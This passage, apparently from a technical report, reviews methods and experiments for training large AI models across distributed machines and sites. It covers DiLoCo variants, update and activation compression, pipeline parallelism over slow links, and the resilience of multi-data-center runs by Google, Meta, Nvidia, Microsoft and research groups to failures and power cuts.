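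Faster internet connections therefore wouldn't remove most of the penalty for a network of small machines. It also gets harder to give each machine enough text. If 10,000 replicas shared DeepSeek-V3's largest batch of 63 million tokens, each would get about 6,300 tokens per step, or three passages of the length used in these experiments. Raising the total batch would help each replica, but a batch above the critical size would waste computing in a different way.

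The noise from small batches can sometimes help training. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studied training that goes over the same text several times, which risks making a model memorize the text instead of learning from it. The noise seemed to delay this memorization. Of the approaches tested, only periodic synchronization showed promise for keeping this benefit while training in parallel. DiLoCo could therefore be more attractive if companies run short of new text.

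### Decoupled DiLoCo

In April 2026, Google published a version of DiLoCo in which the replicas no longer wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls each replica, together with its chips, a learner. A separate program, the syncer, stores the shared model and the outer optimizer.

The learners never stop to synchronize. After every step, each sends the syncer a short message with the number of steps and tokens it has completed. The experiments divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronized one per step, so each fragment was synchronized every 24 steps. The syncer collects the current fragment from the available learners, combines the versions, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back. This exchange happens in the background and may take up to two steps.

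Two rules determine how long the syncer waits. The minimum quorum is the smallest number of learners it needs before it can continue, which Google usually set to one. The grace window is extra time for others to report, taken from the time left over before the result is due:

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

If a step takes 5 seconds and the two bracketed terms total 4 seconds, there are 6 seconds to spare. The syncer uses at most part of that time, so the grace window doesn't delay training.

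Google tested both rules on a model with 2 billion parameters, using learners of different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput (the share of allocated computing time spent on useful steps) was 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the syncer mostly updated the model from one learner at a time. Goodput rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window kept goodput at 100% and raised the score to 37.0.

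The syncer also gives a learner more weight if it has processed more tokens since the last update. A learner that has taken half as many steps with the same batch size gets half the weight, and one that is offline gets none. The learners' outer gradients point in nearly unrelated directions, so a plain average gets shorter as learners are added. With 16 learners, it is about a quarter as long as a single gradient. Google therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately, which raised the average image score with 16 learners from 28.2 to 33.6.

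When a learner returns after a short interruption, it continues from its old parameters and receives each newer fragment when it is next synced. After a long interruption, it copies the parameters and inner optimizer state from a healthy learner. It stores updates from the syncer during the copy and applies them afterwards. The other learners keep training, provided the links can carry the extra data quickly enough.

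### Training through simulated failures

Google used this design to estimate what would happen in very large clusters. It assumed that each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, that means a failure about every 26 seconds. Each failure takes out a slice, a group of chips that the software manages as a unit, until the failed chip recovers.

The main comparison was with elastic data parallelism, in which the software removes the affected slice and continues with the rest. Each time a slice is removed or returns, all the chips stop for tens of seconds, whereas in Decoupled DiLoCo only the affected learner stops. The table shows the modeled goodput.

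| Simulated chips | Data parallelism, not elastic | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled, 8 learners | Decoupled, 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

As a rule of thumb, a system with eight learners has the same goodput as a single learner with an eighth of the chips. In the table, for example, 1.2 million chips in eight learners reach 88% goodput, the same as 150,000 chips under elastic data parallelism. At least one of the eight learners was computing essentially all the time at that scale.

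Google simulated both the failures and the size of the cluster, using on the order of a thousand real chips and reducing their batches to imitate the failures, but it did train models under those conditions. With failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for elastic data parallelism without failures. A mixture-of-experts model also scored about the same with and without failures.

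Without simulated failures, Google tested dense models (which use all their parameters for every token) with up to 9 billion parameters. At that size, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text and 55.3 on images, against 67.8 and 56.2 for data parallelism. In tests on a smaller model, scores fell slightly with 16 learners. Compressing transmissions to 4 bits per parameter raised the loss by 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

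*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) had less success combining DiLoCo with a small open-source training program. According to Google's team, that version did worse than data parallelism even in pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The team argues that later training doesn't repair such a gap, so DiLoCo has to match data parallelism from the start.

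These replicas need little bandwidth. Google estimates that for a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centers, with steps of 5 seconds and learners that send 4 bits per parameter, links of 0.17 Gbit/s would keep the chips busy 95% of the time. Data parallelism would need 40 Gbit/s. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners across the Midwest, the South, the Great Plains and the West, about as fast as with all eight in one data center. Those locations probably include at least two of the synchronous grids.

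### Losing a whole site or the syncer

Google drew the number of simulated chip failures at random for each step, so failures were spread over time and usually disabled a small part of one learner. A power cut would disable every chip at a site at once, possibly at several sites and for hours. Google's published tests don't include the unplanned loss of a whole site.

The design should handle the loss of a site. If each of eight equal sites runs one learner, losing one leaves seven-eighths of the computing, and with a quorum of one the run could continue even with a single site. In the closest test, learners joined and left on a schedule, imitating spare capacity available only at certain times of day. A run with a permanent base of four learners grew to as many as 16 and shrank again. Its final scores were about the same as those of a run with four learners throughout, and it finished in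 62% of the time. This suggests that the training method can cope with losing three-quarters of its learners, although planned departures don't test how the software responds to abrupt ones.

The syncer is a more serious weak point. It runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, in machines that Google chose because it considers them very stable. It has one part for each learner, and all the parts work together to combine each fragment. Each part is supposed to keep running when its learner is offline, but it couldn't if both were in the same building and lost power together. None of the published tests cuts off the syncer.

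Without the syncer, the learners could keep taking steps for a while, because they don't wait for its replies. But they would stop receiving shared updates and gradually diverge into separate models. The operators could restart from a checkpoint, which Google keeps for failures the algorithm can't handle. A spare syncer at another site, on a different grid, would probably cost little compared with the learners' chips, because a syncer needs much less computing and memory than a learner.

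Removing the central point altogether seems harder. NoLoCo, another variant of DiLoCo, avoids any exchange among all the replicas. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a reimplementation of NoLoCo, without one of its features, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After 10 billion tokens, the reimplementation had a perplexity of 22.65, worse than DiLoCo's 18.65, even though it synchronized twice as often. When it used DiLoCo's settings, its training broke down after about 5,000 steps.

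## Experiments with compressed updates and models split between machines

A replica that synchronizes rarely still sends one number per parameter at each synchronization. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 140 GB, which takes over five hours to upload at 60 Mbit/s. Compression can make the upload dozens of times smaller. But the model still has to fit into the memory of the machine that trains it, so researchers have also tried splitting one replica between several machines connected by slow links.

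### Sending fewer bits and fewer numbers

Quantization can shrink 16-bit numbers by a factor of 16 at most, and usually by less. In Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, even 2 bits per number were too few.

Top-k sparsification can save much more by sending only the k largest corrections in each block of the model. The replica also has to send their positions, which take 12 bits each in a block of 4,096 values. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 6.6 bits per position when sending 128 values per block, which is still about three times the 2 bits used for each value.

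If the replica simply threw away the small corrections, a parameter that needs a small change in every round might never get one. Error feedback prevents this. The replica stores whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next round's corrections:

sent = largest entries of (stored + new)

stored for the next round = stored + new − sent

Suppose a model has two parameters, A and B, and a replica may send only one number per round.

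| Round | New corrections (A, B) | With stored amounts added | Sent | Stored for next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 | A: 6 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | −5, 3 | −5, 6 | B: 6 | −5, 0 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | −1, 3 | B: 3 | −1, 0 |

B's corrections add up to 9, and all 9 arrive. A's add up to 5, and the replica has sent 6 and stored −1 for later. Without error feedback, A would have had the larger correction in every round, and B would never have changed.

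The stored corrections take up memory, usually 4 bytes per parameter on top of the 16 that training already needs.

### What compression costs in quality

DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization) compresses the exchange at every step. It applies top-k to the momentum, a running average of past gradients, and subtracts what it sends. The unsent part stays in the momentum, so storing it takes no extra memory. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024, *DeMo*) trained models with about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For the larger model, DeMo cut the data each chip sent per step by a factor of 44, from 2,417 MB to 55 MB. That model scored 47% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, compared with 43% for ordinary training with AdamW.

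Sarfi and colleagues propose SparseLoCo, which combines infrequent synchronization with top-k sparsification, 2-bit quantization and error feedback. The table shows their results for a model with 512 million parameters and eight replicas. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo synchronized every 15 steps. Each total is the message size times the number of exchanges.

| Method | Message size | Exchanges | Total per replica | Loss |
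|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism (AdamW) | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8 bits | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.1% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.8% of values | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo almost matched data parallelism when it sent 3.1% of the values in its updates, while sending about 890 times less data overall. DeMo did clearly worse here than in tests by its developers, Peng and colleagues, perhaps because they used recommended learning rates for AdamW in their main runs instead of tuning them.

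SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo while sending less. Sarfi and colleagues think the stored corrections serve the same purpose as DiLoCo's outer momentum, which SparseLoCo leaves out. Adding top-k to DiLoCo without other changes made it much worse. The choice of values also matters, since sending a random 3.1% gave a loss of 2.98. Using 2 bits per value instead of 32 made no difference, unlike in Google's tests, probably because of error feedback. With 1 bit, the loss rose sharply to 4.79.

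The savings from synchronizing rarely and from sending fewer values don't simply multiply. With eight replicas, the best results came from sending about 3% of the values every 15 steps, 12.5% every 50 steps, or 25% every 100 steps, which all average 0.2–0.25% of the values per training step. A longer interval therefore gives the replicas more time between exchanges but hardly reduces total traffic unless the developers accept a worse model.

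SparseLoCo also doesn't remove the penalty for using many replicas. When the 512-million-parameter model synchronized every 50 steps, SparseLoCo's best loss rose from 2.78 with eight replicas to 2.88 with 32, while DiLoCo's rose from 2.81 to 2.93. In the largest controlled test, with 2 billion parameters and 16 replicas, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data parallelism.

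Each replica also has to download more as the number of replicas grows. Each one picks different positions, so adding the messages around a ring would gradually fill in the gaps and undo the compression. The simple alternative is for each replica to download all the others' messages.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *SCAPE* by having all the chips use the same list of positions. Each chip chooses the positions for its own part of the model, and all of them use the combined list one step later. They trained a 500-million-parameter model while exchanging only 1% of the values. The validation loss, measured on text held back from training, was 2.31, compared with 2.30 for AdamW. The difference in training loss was larger (2.17 against 2.10). Training took 1.40 days instead of 2.47, even with fast 400 Gbit/s links.

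Zheng and colleagues tested SCAPE only on a supercomputer with fast links. The DeMo results come from 64 H100s and show how much data the chips sent, not how long training would take over a slow connection. Sarfi and colleagues timed SparseLoCo over links limited to about 300 Mbit/s, and it reached DiLoCo's final loss about two hours sooner than DiLoCo did. *Covenant-72B* (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the public internet.

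### Memory keeps small machines out

If a replica of a 70-billion-parameter model sent 3.1% of its values, as in the best small test, it would upload about 2.4 GB. An ordinary home connection could send that in five minutes at 60 Mbit/s, but an ordinary home computer couldn't hold the training state, which takes up 1,120 GB even before the error store.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) points out that every form of data parallelism requires each participant to have enough memory for the full model. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold the training state of at most 1.5 billion parameters. The suggested hardware for the 72-billion-parameter run was eight Nvidia B200 data center chips per replica.

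Long (2024) notes in *Decentralized Training Looms* that one layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Its training state would take eight times as much, about 16 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card with some room for intermediate results. The model has 80 layers, so about 80 such cards could hold one replica between them. Long works at Pluralis Research, a company that develops this kind of training, but the memory arithmetic is straightforward.

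### Pipelines over slow links

Machines in a pipeline pass each other intermediate results called activations. After the last layer, gradients travel back along the same path. Engineers cut each batch into small pieces so that all the machines can stay busy, working on different pieces at the same time.

The activations are one list of numbers per token, each as long as the model's width. With a width of 4,096 and 16 bits per number, the activations for 1,024 tokens take up about 8 MB. Sending them to the next machine at 80 Mbit/s takes 0.84 seconds, and sending the gradients back takes the same time.

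Wider models make better use of a slow link. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, call this the square-cube law. For each token, the amount of data sent grows in proportion to the width. The computation grows roughly with its square, because a layer's main matrices have about width × width entries. Doubling the width thus doubles the data but quadruples the work, and the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. (The name comes from a simplified version in which the number of tokens grows too, so data grows with the square and computation with the cube.)

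Ryabinin and colleagues tested this on Nvidia V100 chips with 500 Mbit/s links. The chips were busy 32% of the time with a model width of 4,096, and 82% of the time with the 12,288 width of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, reduced these figures to 15% and 60%. Chips newer than the V100 would finish each piece sooner and spend more of their time waiting, so they need faster links or more compression.

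The researchers also ran their system, SWARM, on 400 cloud machines with small Nvidia T4 chips, which the cloud provider could take back at any time. Over about four weeks, the model learned about as well as with ordinary data parallelism on 128 much faster A100s. The model had 1 billion parameters but reused them in several layers, so training it took as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model.

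### Compressing what passes between layers

Activations are harder to compress than updates. An error in one layer's activations affects every later layer and can grow along the way. Training failed when Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (*Subspace Networks*, 2025) compressed activations about a hundredfold with top-k and other standard methods.

Their own method, which Pluralis uses in what it calls Protocol Models, changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. It works as follows:

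1. Each token starts with a list of numbers from a lookup table, and every layer adds something to the list. The activations are therefore the starting values plus everything the layers have added.
2. The method restricts the matrices that produce these additions. In a model with a width of 4,096, every addition has to be a combination of the same 40 patterns.
3. The sending machine subtracts the fixed part of the starting values and sends 40 numbers per token, one for each pattern.
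4. The receiving machine rebuilds all 4,096 numbers from the 40 and adds the fixed part back from its own copy of the table.

Gradients travel back in the same form. The transmission itself loses nothing, but the restriction could still make the model learn less well.

Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight graphics chips, compressing the data sent between them. Over simulated 80 Mbit/s links, the model processed 592 tokens per second, compared with 603 over 100 Gbit/s links and 36 over the slow links without compression. After 12 hours of training with compression over the slow links, its perplexity on text from Wikipedia was 23.01, compared with 23.08 over the fast links. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 chips spread over four cloud regions in North America, Europe and Asia, with real connections of 60 to 350 Mbit/s. With compression,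 training was as fast as in a single region. Without it, training was 13 times slower.

Later studies by other teams found that this kind of compression does reduce model quality. In *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026), the model learns its own compression during training. A 2-billion-parameter model with 128-fold compression reached a perplexity of 21.77, against 21.75 without compression. However, the compressed model used Muon, a newer optimizer that also speeds up ordinary training, while the uncompressed one used AdamW. In a shorter test in which both used AdamW, the compressed model had a loss of 4.05 after 12 hours, compared with 3.86 for the uncompressed one. The gap was not due to speed, because the compressed model processed slightly more tokens over 80 Mbit/s links than the uncompressed one did over 10 Gbit/s.

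### Combining the methods

A large network of small machines would need both kinds of compression, one within each group of machines that shares a replica and one between the groups. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined SparseLoCo with an adapted version of the Pluralis method to train a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas, each split into four stages.

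Compressing the activations eightfold raised the loss from 2.73 to 2.84, and 96-fold compression raised it to 2.96. Part of the reason may be that the model was narrower, so 96-fold compression left only 16 numbers per token instead of 40. But eightfold compression left 192 and still raised the loss, even in a separate test with ordinary synchronization at every step (from 2.75 to 2.81). In a test of a 1-billion-parameter model with two replicas, eightfold compression raised the loss by 5.9%, so there is no sign yet that larger models avoid this increase.

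More training can make up for some of this. With 20% more text, the 512-million-parameter model reached 2.78. When half the replicas ran without activation compression, as they could in well-connected data centers, it reached 2.75. A network could therefore combine full replicas in data centers with groups of small machines.

Obeidi and colleagues simulated the effect of slow links instead of training over them. They estimate that chips training a 70-billion-parameter model split into four stages would be busy more than 97% of the time with links of 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s. Each stage would still hold about 280 GB of training state, far too much for a home computer.

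Sarfi and colleagues also combined SparseLoCo with Streaming DiLoCo's method of sending the model in pieces. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this cut peak traffic to a third without changing the loss. Epoch AI expects that developers could combine enough of these techniques to train much larger models over the internet, but it cautioned in December 2025 that many had not been tested at scale or in combination.

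### Groups that depend on every member

Splitting a replica between machines makes it more fragile, just as adding sites makes a synchronized run more fragile. If 80 machines each hold one layer and each is available 99% of the time, all 80 are available at once only 45% of the time (0.99^80).

SWARM deals with this by assigning each stage to several machines. If one disappears, the machines before it send their activations to another that holds the same layers. Machines can also move to an overloaded stage after downloading its parameters from the machines already there. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this with a 32-hour record of T4 machines coming and going. In the last hour, the system ran at 45% of the best possible speed without such moves, compared with 89% when machines could move every five minutes.

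Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one machine left. Suppose a power cut stops a random half of the machines in a network with 80 stages. With five machines per stage, there is an 8% chance that every stage survives; with ten, the chance is 92%. Real power cuts hit neighboring machines together, so the copies of each stage would need to be on different grids. SWARM doesn't arrange this by itself, and it sends more work over fast connections, which tends to concentrate work on nearby machines.

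The opposite arrangement makes sense if each group holds a separate replica, as in the work by Obeidi and colleagues, who suggest grouping machines by proximity or bandwidth. A local power cut would then stop one group and leave the others running. If every group had members in every region, a cut in any one region could stop them all.

None of these studies tested a power cut. The SWARM experiments included machines that left unexpectedly, but compressed the activations only to 8 bits and synchronized in the ordinary way within each stage. Obeidi and colleagues combined infrequent synchronization with much stronger compression, but did not test machines dropping out.

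## Training runs by one organization across several sites

Large AI companies already train single models across several data centers, usually over fast private links. They have published few details, and in most of the runs they describe, the sites synchronize at every step. When Google DeepMind presented Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026, Douillard (2026) wrote that the best models were still trained on identical chips kept in near-perfect synchronization.

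Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks that join large clusters across regions. But a finished network doesn't prove that anyone has trained a model over it, because the same fiber can carry users' requests, copies of data, or separate jobs running at different sites.

### Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.5

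Google trained its Gemini models at several sites, with several clusters at each. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* collects what the company has said about the method. Each "superpod" of 4,096 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, held one replica of the model. The superpods trained synchronously with data parallelism, both within and between data centers. Google also stored extra copies of the model inside a superpod so that training could restart quickly after a failure.

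OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, according to Lockwood. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centers, but note that the exact distances between the sites aren't public. The sizes of the models aren't public either.

There are hints that the distances were short. *Multi Datacenter Training*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes three Google sites about 15 miles (24 km) from each other around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. SemiAnalysis expected the four to form a gigawatt training cluster by 2026, but this doesn't show where Gemini was trained. An OpenAI paper that Lockwood quotes, on the power swings that big training jobs cause, mentions jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". Such jobs would be poorly placed to survive a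 grid failure, but the paper is about training jobs in general, not GPT-4.5 in particular.

### Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia

Nvidia has published more about its test between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The company trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 chips, first with all of them in Chicago and then with half in each city. The chips ran at 51% of their peak speed in one data center and 49% across two.

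At two bytes per entry, one gradient for this model is 680 GB. Nvidia kept most of the traffic off the long link by averaging in three stages:

1. The chips in each data center add up their gradients. Each chip ends up with the total for one slice of the model.
2. Each chip exchanges its slice with a counterpart in the other data center.
3. The chips in each data center share the finished slices with each other.

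Only the second stage uses the long link, so adding replicas inside a data center doesn't increase the traffic between cities. The software also cuts the transfer into chunks and sends them while the chips are computing.

Nvidia doesn't report the link speed, and it compares training speed but not the quality of the finished model. The missing quality comparison matters little, because averaging at every step gives practically the same updates wherever the chips are. The test also used far fewer chips than the largest runs, so equipment failures were much less likely to interrupt it.

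### Meta's runs in neighboring buildings

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 spread over several, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). The buildings were close together. Meta measured that 99% of the traffic between them arrived within 85 microseconds, and a signal can travel at most about 17 km through fiber in that time. The links between buildings had only a third to an eighth of the capacity the chips would need to communicate at full speed, but this was enough because only 11.3% of the traffic left a building.

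Li and colleagues consider only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, because other methods would complicate model developers' work. That rules out synchronizing rarely, as DiLoCo does, or sending compressed, approximate updates. Companies with fast fiber may avoid DiLoCo for the same reason, even if it works.

To study longer distances, the researchers connected clusters through up to 500 km of fiber on spools and simulated a run on 100,000 chips. In the simulation, raising the delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 km of fiber, made each step only 7% longer with data parallelism between buildings and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism. But if the network also lost 0.02% of its packets (the small units in which data travels), the same increase in delay made steps 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with pipeline parallelism. The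 sender has to resend lost data, and over a long link it takes longer to detect the loss. The simple formula of travel time plus transmission time leaves out this extra time. Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as the network inside a building.

When a mixture-of-experts model is trained with data parallelism, replicas have to exchange gradients for every expert, so traffic grows with the number of experts. The activations that pass between layers don't grow in the same way. In a test on 128 H100s, using a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts and a link at a sixteenth of full capacity, training was 49% faster when each cluster held different layers than when each held different replicas. A company that wants the fastest training may therefore split the model so that no site has all of it.

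### Prometheus

Meta's next system, Prometheus, is in New Albany, Ohio. Meta trained the Muse models, including the frontier model Muse Wonder, on its finished first phase, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). By October 2026 the system had hundreds of thousands of chips in several connected buildings. Meta plans to expand it to about a million chips, all working in lockstep. The part that has trained frontier models is therefore much smaller than the planned system.

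Goodput was above 85% in pre-training and above 90% in reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model practices tasks and learns from the scores. Interruptions occurred on average once per 47,000 chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 28 minutes and could lose about four minutes each time while keeping its goodput at 85%.

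Meta has since improved the figure to more than 54,000 chip-hours between interruptions. At that rate, a million chips working in lockstep would still be interrupted roughly every three minutes. Meta would have to make the chips much more reliable, recover from failures in seconds, or let most of the machine continue without the failed part. The last option would also help in a power cut.

Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer designed to carry 16 to 48 Pbit/s between each pair of regions, more than the 6 Pbit/s in Epoch AI's 10 GW design. Prometheus itself, however, stays within one larger region. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* describes several campuses on one network, with gas generators on site. The generators could keep some of the chips running through a grid failure if Meta has equipped them to operate without the grid.

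### Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites

Microsoft's Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta are much further apart, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km), according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. The Atlanta site came online in October 2025. TechInformed reports that within a year Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber to its AI network, which serves OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own AI teams.

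Lockwood quotes a Microsoft executive who said earlier in 2025 that the company's AI network had a capacity of up to 400 Tbit/s. That figure is for the whole network, so the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta may be slower. Even an eighth of that capacity would give the link the 50 Tbit/s that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need if it kept the proportions of the 10 GW design.

It's less clear what Microsoft has done with the link. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a looser arrangement, in which the network allocates different kinds of work, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data production, across the sites. Both describe the network and its purpose, but neither establishes that any one model has trained synchronously across Wisconsin and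 Georgia.

Reinforcement learning would suit such a network because much of the work is inference. In an experiment in *TensorHub* (2026), chips in one data center updated the model while chips in another used it to generate practice answers. In a 68-second training step, the generating chips waited 7.8 seconds for the new parameters. Once one copy of the model had downloaded them over the slow link, other copies in the same data center could get them in 0.45 seconds. Having an additional copy download them in the background could avoid most of the remaining wait.

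If a power cut hit the data center generating answers in this experiment, the training site would still have the current model and could continue with chips elsewhere. If the training site lost power, the generating site could keep producing answers, but no model would be trained on them.

### Two runs between continents

Two runs in late 2026 covered much longer distances, and their results appear to contradict each other. The AI company Core Automation trained a mixture-of-experts model at two sites about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart and reported that it was slightly better than a model trained in the standard way. Researchers at SURF (the Dutch organization for research computing) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used three supercomputers and got a clearly worse model (Palanciyan, van Osch et al., 2026, *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*).

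| | Core Automation | SURF and Oak Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Sites | 2 | 3 |
| Greatest distance | about 14,500 km | 7,400 km |
| Link speed | 25 Gbit/s | about 0.24 Gbit/s in practice |
| Reported result | about 1% fewer bits per byte | perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 |
| Loss compared with ordinary training | about 1% lower | about 6% higher |

Bits per byte is the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text. It is proportional to loss if the models split text into tokens in the same way, so the last row puts the two results on the same scale. The link speed for SURF and Oak Ridge is estimated from the time replicas at one of the sites took to send and receive 1.32 gibibytes, including software delays.

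Core Automation's 25 Gbit/s link was slow for ordinary data parallelism. Sending a gradient for 32 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes about 20 seconds at that speed, of which less than a tenth of a second is signal travel time. Unless the training steps were very long, the sites must have synchronized less often than once per step or compressed what they sent.

The SURF and Oak Ridge run used DiLoCo and synchronized every 100 steps. It was small, using only one node at each of three supercomputers, with four H100s at Snellius in the Netherlands and four AMD chips each at LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee.

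Distance between sites slows each exchange but doesn't change the numbers that arrive, so it can't explain why the results differ. Model quality depends on how the developers divide the batch, how often the replicas synchronize, and how well the settings suit the method.

Model size probably explains part of the difference. A small gain at 32 billion parameters fits the pattern that Charles and colleagues found for DiLoCo with two replicas. But their 335-million-parameter model lost less than 1% even with four replicas, so size alone can't account for 6%.

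Palanciyan and colleagues point to their setup, which gave both methods the same amount of text, the same number of steps and the same total batch of 96 passages per step. In the two-site run, Snellius processed 32 of those passages and LUMI 64, so each replica took as many steps as the ordinary run but learned from a smaller, noisier batch at each step.

They contrast this with Photon, an earlier system for training across sites, which did better than ordinary training. For the same amount of text, Photon took about eight times as many steps, with smaller batches and higher learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters). Its advantage may have come from the extra steps. Core Automation's 1% gain would be open to the same objection if its two runs differed in steps or tuning. Something other than DiLoCo may have contributed to that gain, since the largest gain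 from DiLoCo in the experiments by Charles and colleagues was 0.4%.

The learning rate is also a reason to doubt the other result, the 6% penalty. Raising the rate lowered the perplexity of ordinary training from 28.2 to 24.5, so the rate used in all the main runs was far from the best. Charles and colleagues found much smaller penalties with tuned settings, so the 6% looks more like the result of one poorly tuned setup than a penalty to expect in any intercontinental run.

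Oddly, the run with three sites did better than the one with two, which ended at a perplexity of 37.5. In the three-site run, which covered longer distances, LUMI and Frontier trained together and then dropped out, and Snellius finished alone. The last part was therefore close to ordinary training, and the three sites never all worked together in that account.

Speed was a bigger problem than quality. The two-site run took 19 hours and 48 minutes, compared with 5 hours and 41 minutes for ordinary training at Snellius. Before the researchers rebalanced the work, the faster site was idle for 75% of each round while it waited for the slower one. Exchanging and saving the model also took about 110 seconds per round, or 32% of the time when the replicas synchronized every 100 steps. That share fell to 5.7% with 1,000 steps per round and 3.1% with 2,000. Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that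 the method is useful because it lets researchers combine more computing time than any single facility would give them.

### Different grids and lost sites

Both intercontinental runs used more than one synchronous grid. Tennessee is on the Eastern Interconnection, Finland on the Nordic grid and the Netherlands on the continental European grid. Core Automation's two sites are farther apart than the width of any synchronous grid. Google's 12-billion-parameter test of Decoupled DiLoCo probably used more than one grid too.

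The sites in the big commercial projects are much less independent. The Eastern Interconnection serves both Fairwater sites, Google's sites in Iowa and Nebraska, Prometheus, and the two data centers in Nvidia's test. Chicago, Ashburn and New Albany even share a grid operator, PJM.

How easily a synchronized run can start again after losing a site depends on where the pieces of the model are:

- In Nvidia's design, each data center holds a complete set of parameters and optimizer values, divided among its own chips. If Ashburn lost power, Chicago would still have everything it needs to continue at half speed, although Nvidia describes no automatic way to do so.
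- Meta's runs on 100,000 chips divided the parameters among chips in different buildings. A building that loses power takes part of the model with it, so Meta would have to go back to a checkpoint. Li and colleagues also tested an arrangement with a full copy in each group of chips. It needs more memory, but was 6.8% faster when the link had a sixteenth of full capacity.

Meta also plans for failures in data halls and power distribution, but the measures it describes reroute traffic around broken network equipment. They keep the surviving buildings connected, but they don't stop the training job from depending on the building that failed.

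Microsoft accepts some risk of losing power. Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture* reports that Fairwater aims for 99.99% availability without giving its AI racks the usual two power feeds. That target allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. A job that needed both sites could be down for up to twice as long.

The SURF and Oak Ridge system is the only one of these that kept a run going when sites were actually lost. A coordinator temporarily assigns each site a few blocks of training text. The site has to keep signaling that it is running, and if it stops, the assignment expires and the coordinator gives the text to another site. The remaining sites continue, even if only one is left, and a site that returns starts from the current model. The coordinator rejects any update based on an outdated version of the model.

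In 23.8 hours, sites left four times. The coordinator took back 25 of the 2,070 blocks it had lent, or 1.2%, and no block was lost or used twice. In one case, a job at Frontier crashed while holding nine blocks. LUMI took over five of them, and Frontier finished the other four after restarting. At a site as fast as LUMI, a crash like this destroys at most about four minutes of computing with 100 steps per round, but could destroy an hour's worth with 2,000 steps, the setting that saves a lot of communication time.

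The coordinator ran on one virtual machine. Its round-trip delay was 3 milliseconds to Snellius and 347 to Frontier, so it was almost certainly in or near the Netherlands. A power cut there could have stopped the exchange between all three sites, even though two of them would still have had electricity.

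## Training runs over the public internet

The SURF and Oak Ridge run connected a few public supercomputers, while decentralized runs use machines from many owners. In DeDLOC, an early project from 2021, 40 volunteers trained a small Bengali language model together. Start-ups have since trained models with billions of parameters in a similar way, though mostly on data center chips rather than home computers.

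### The main runs

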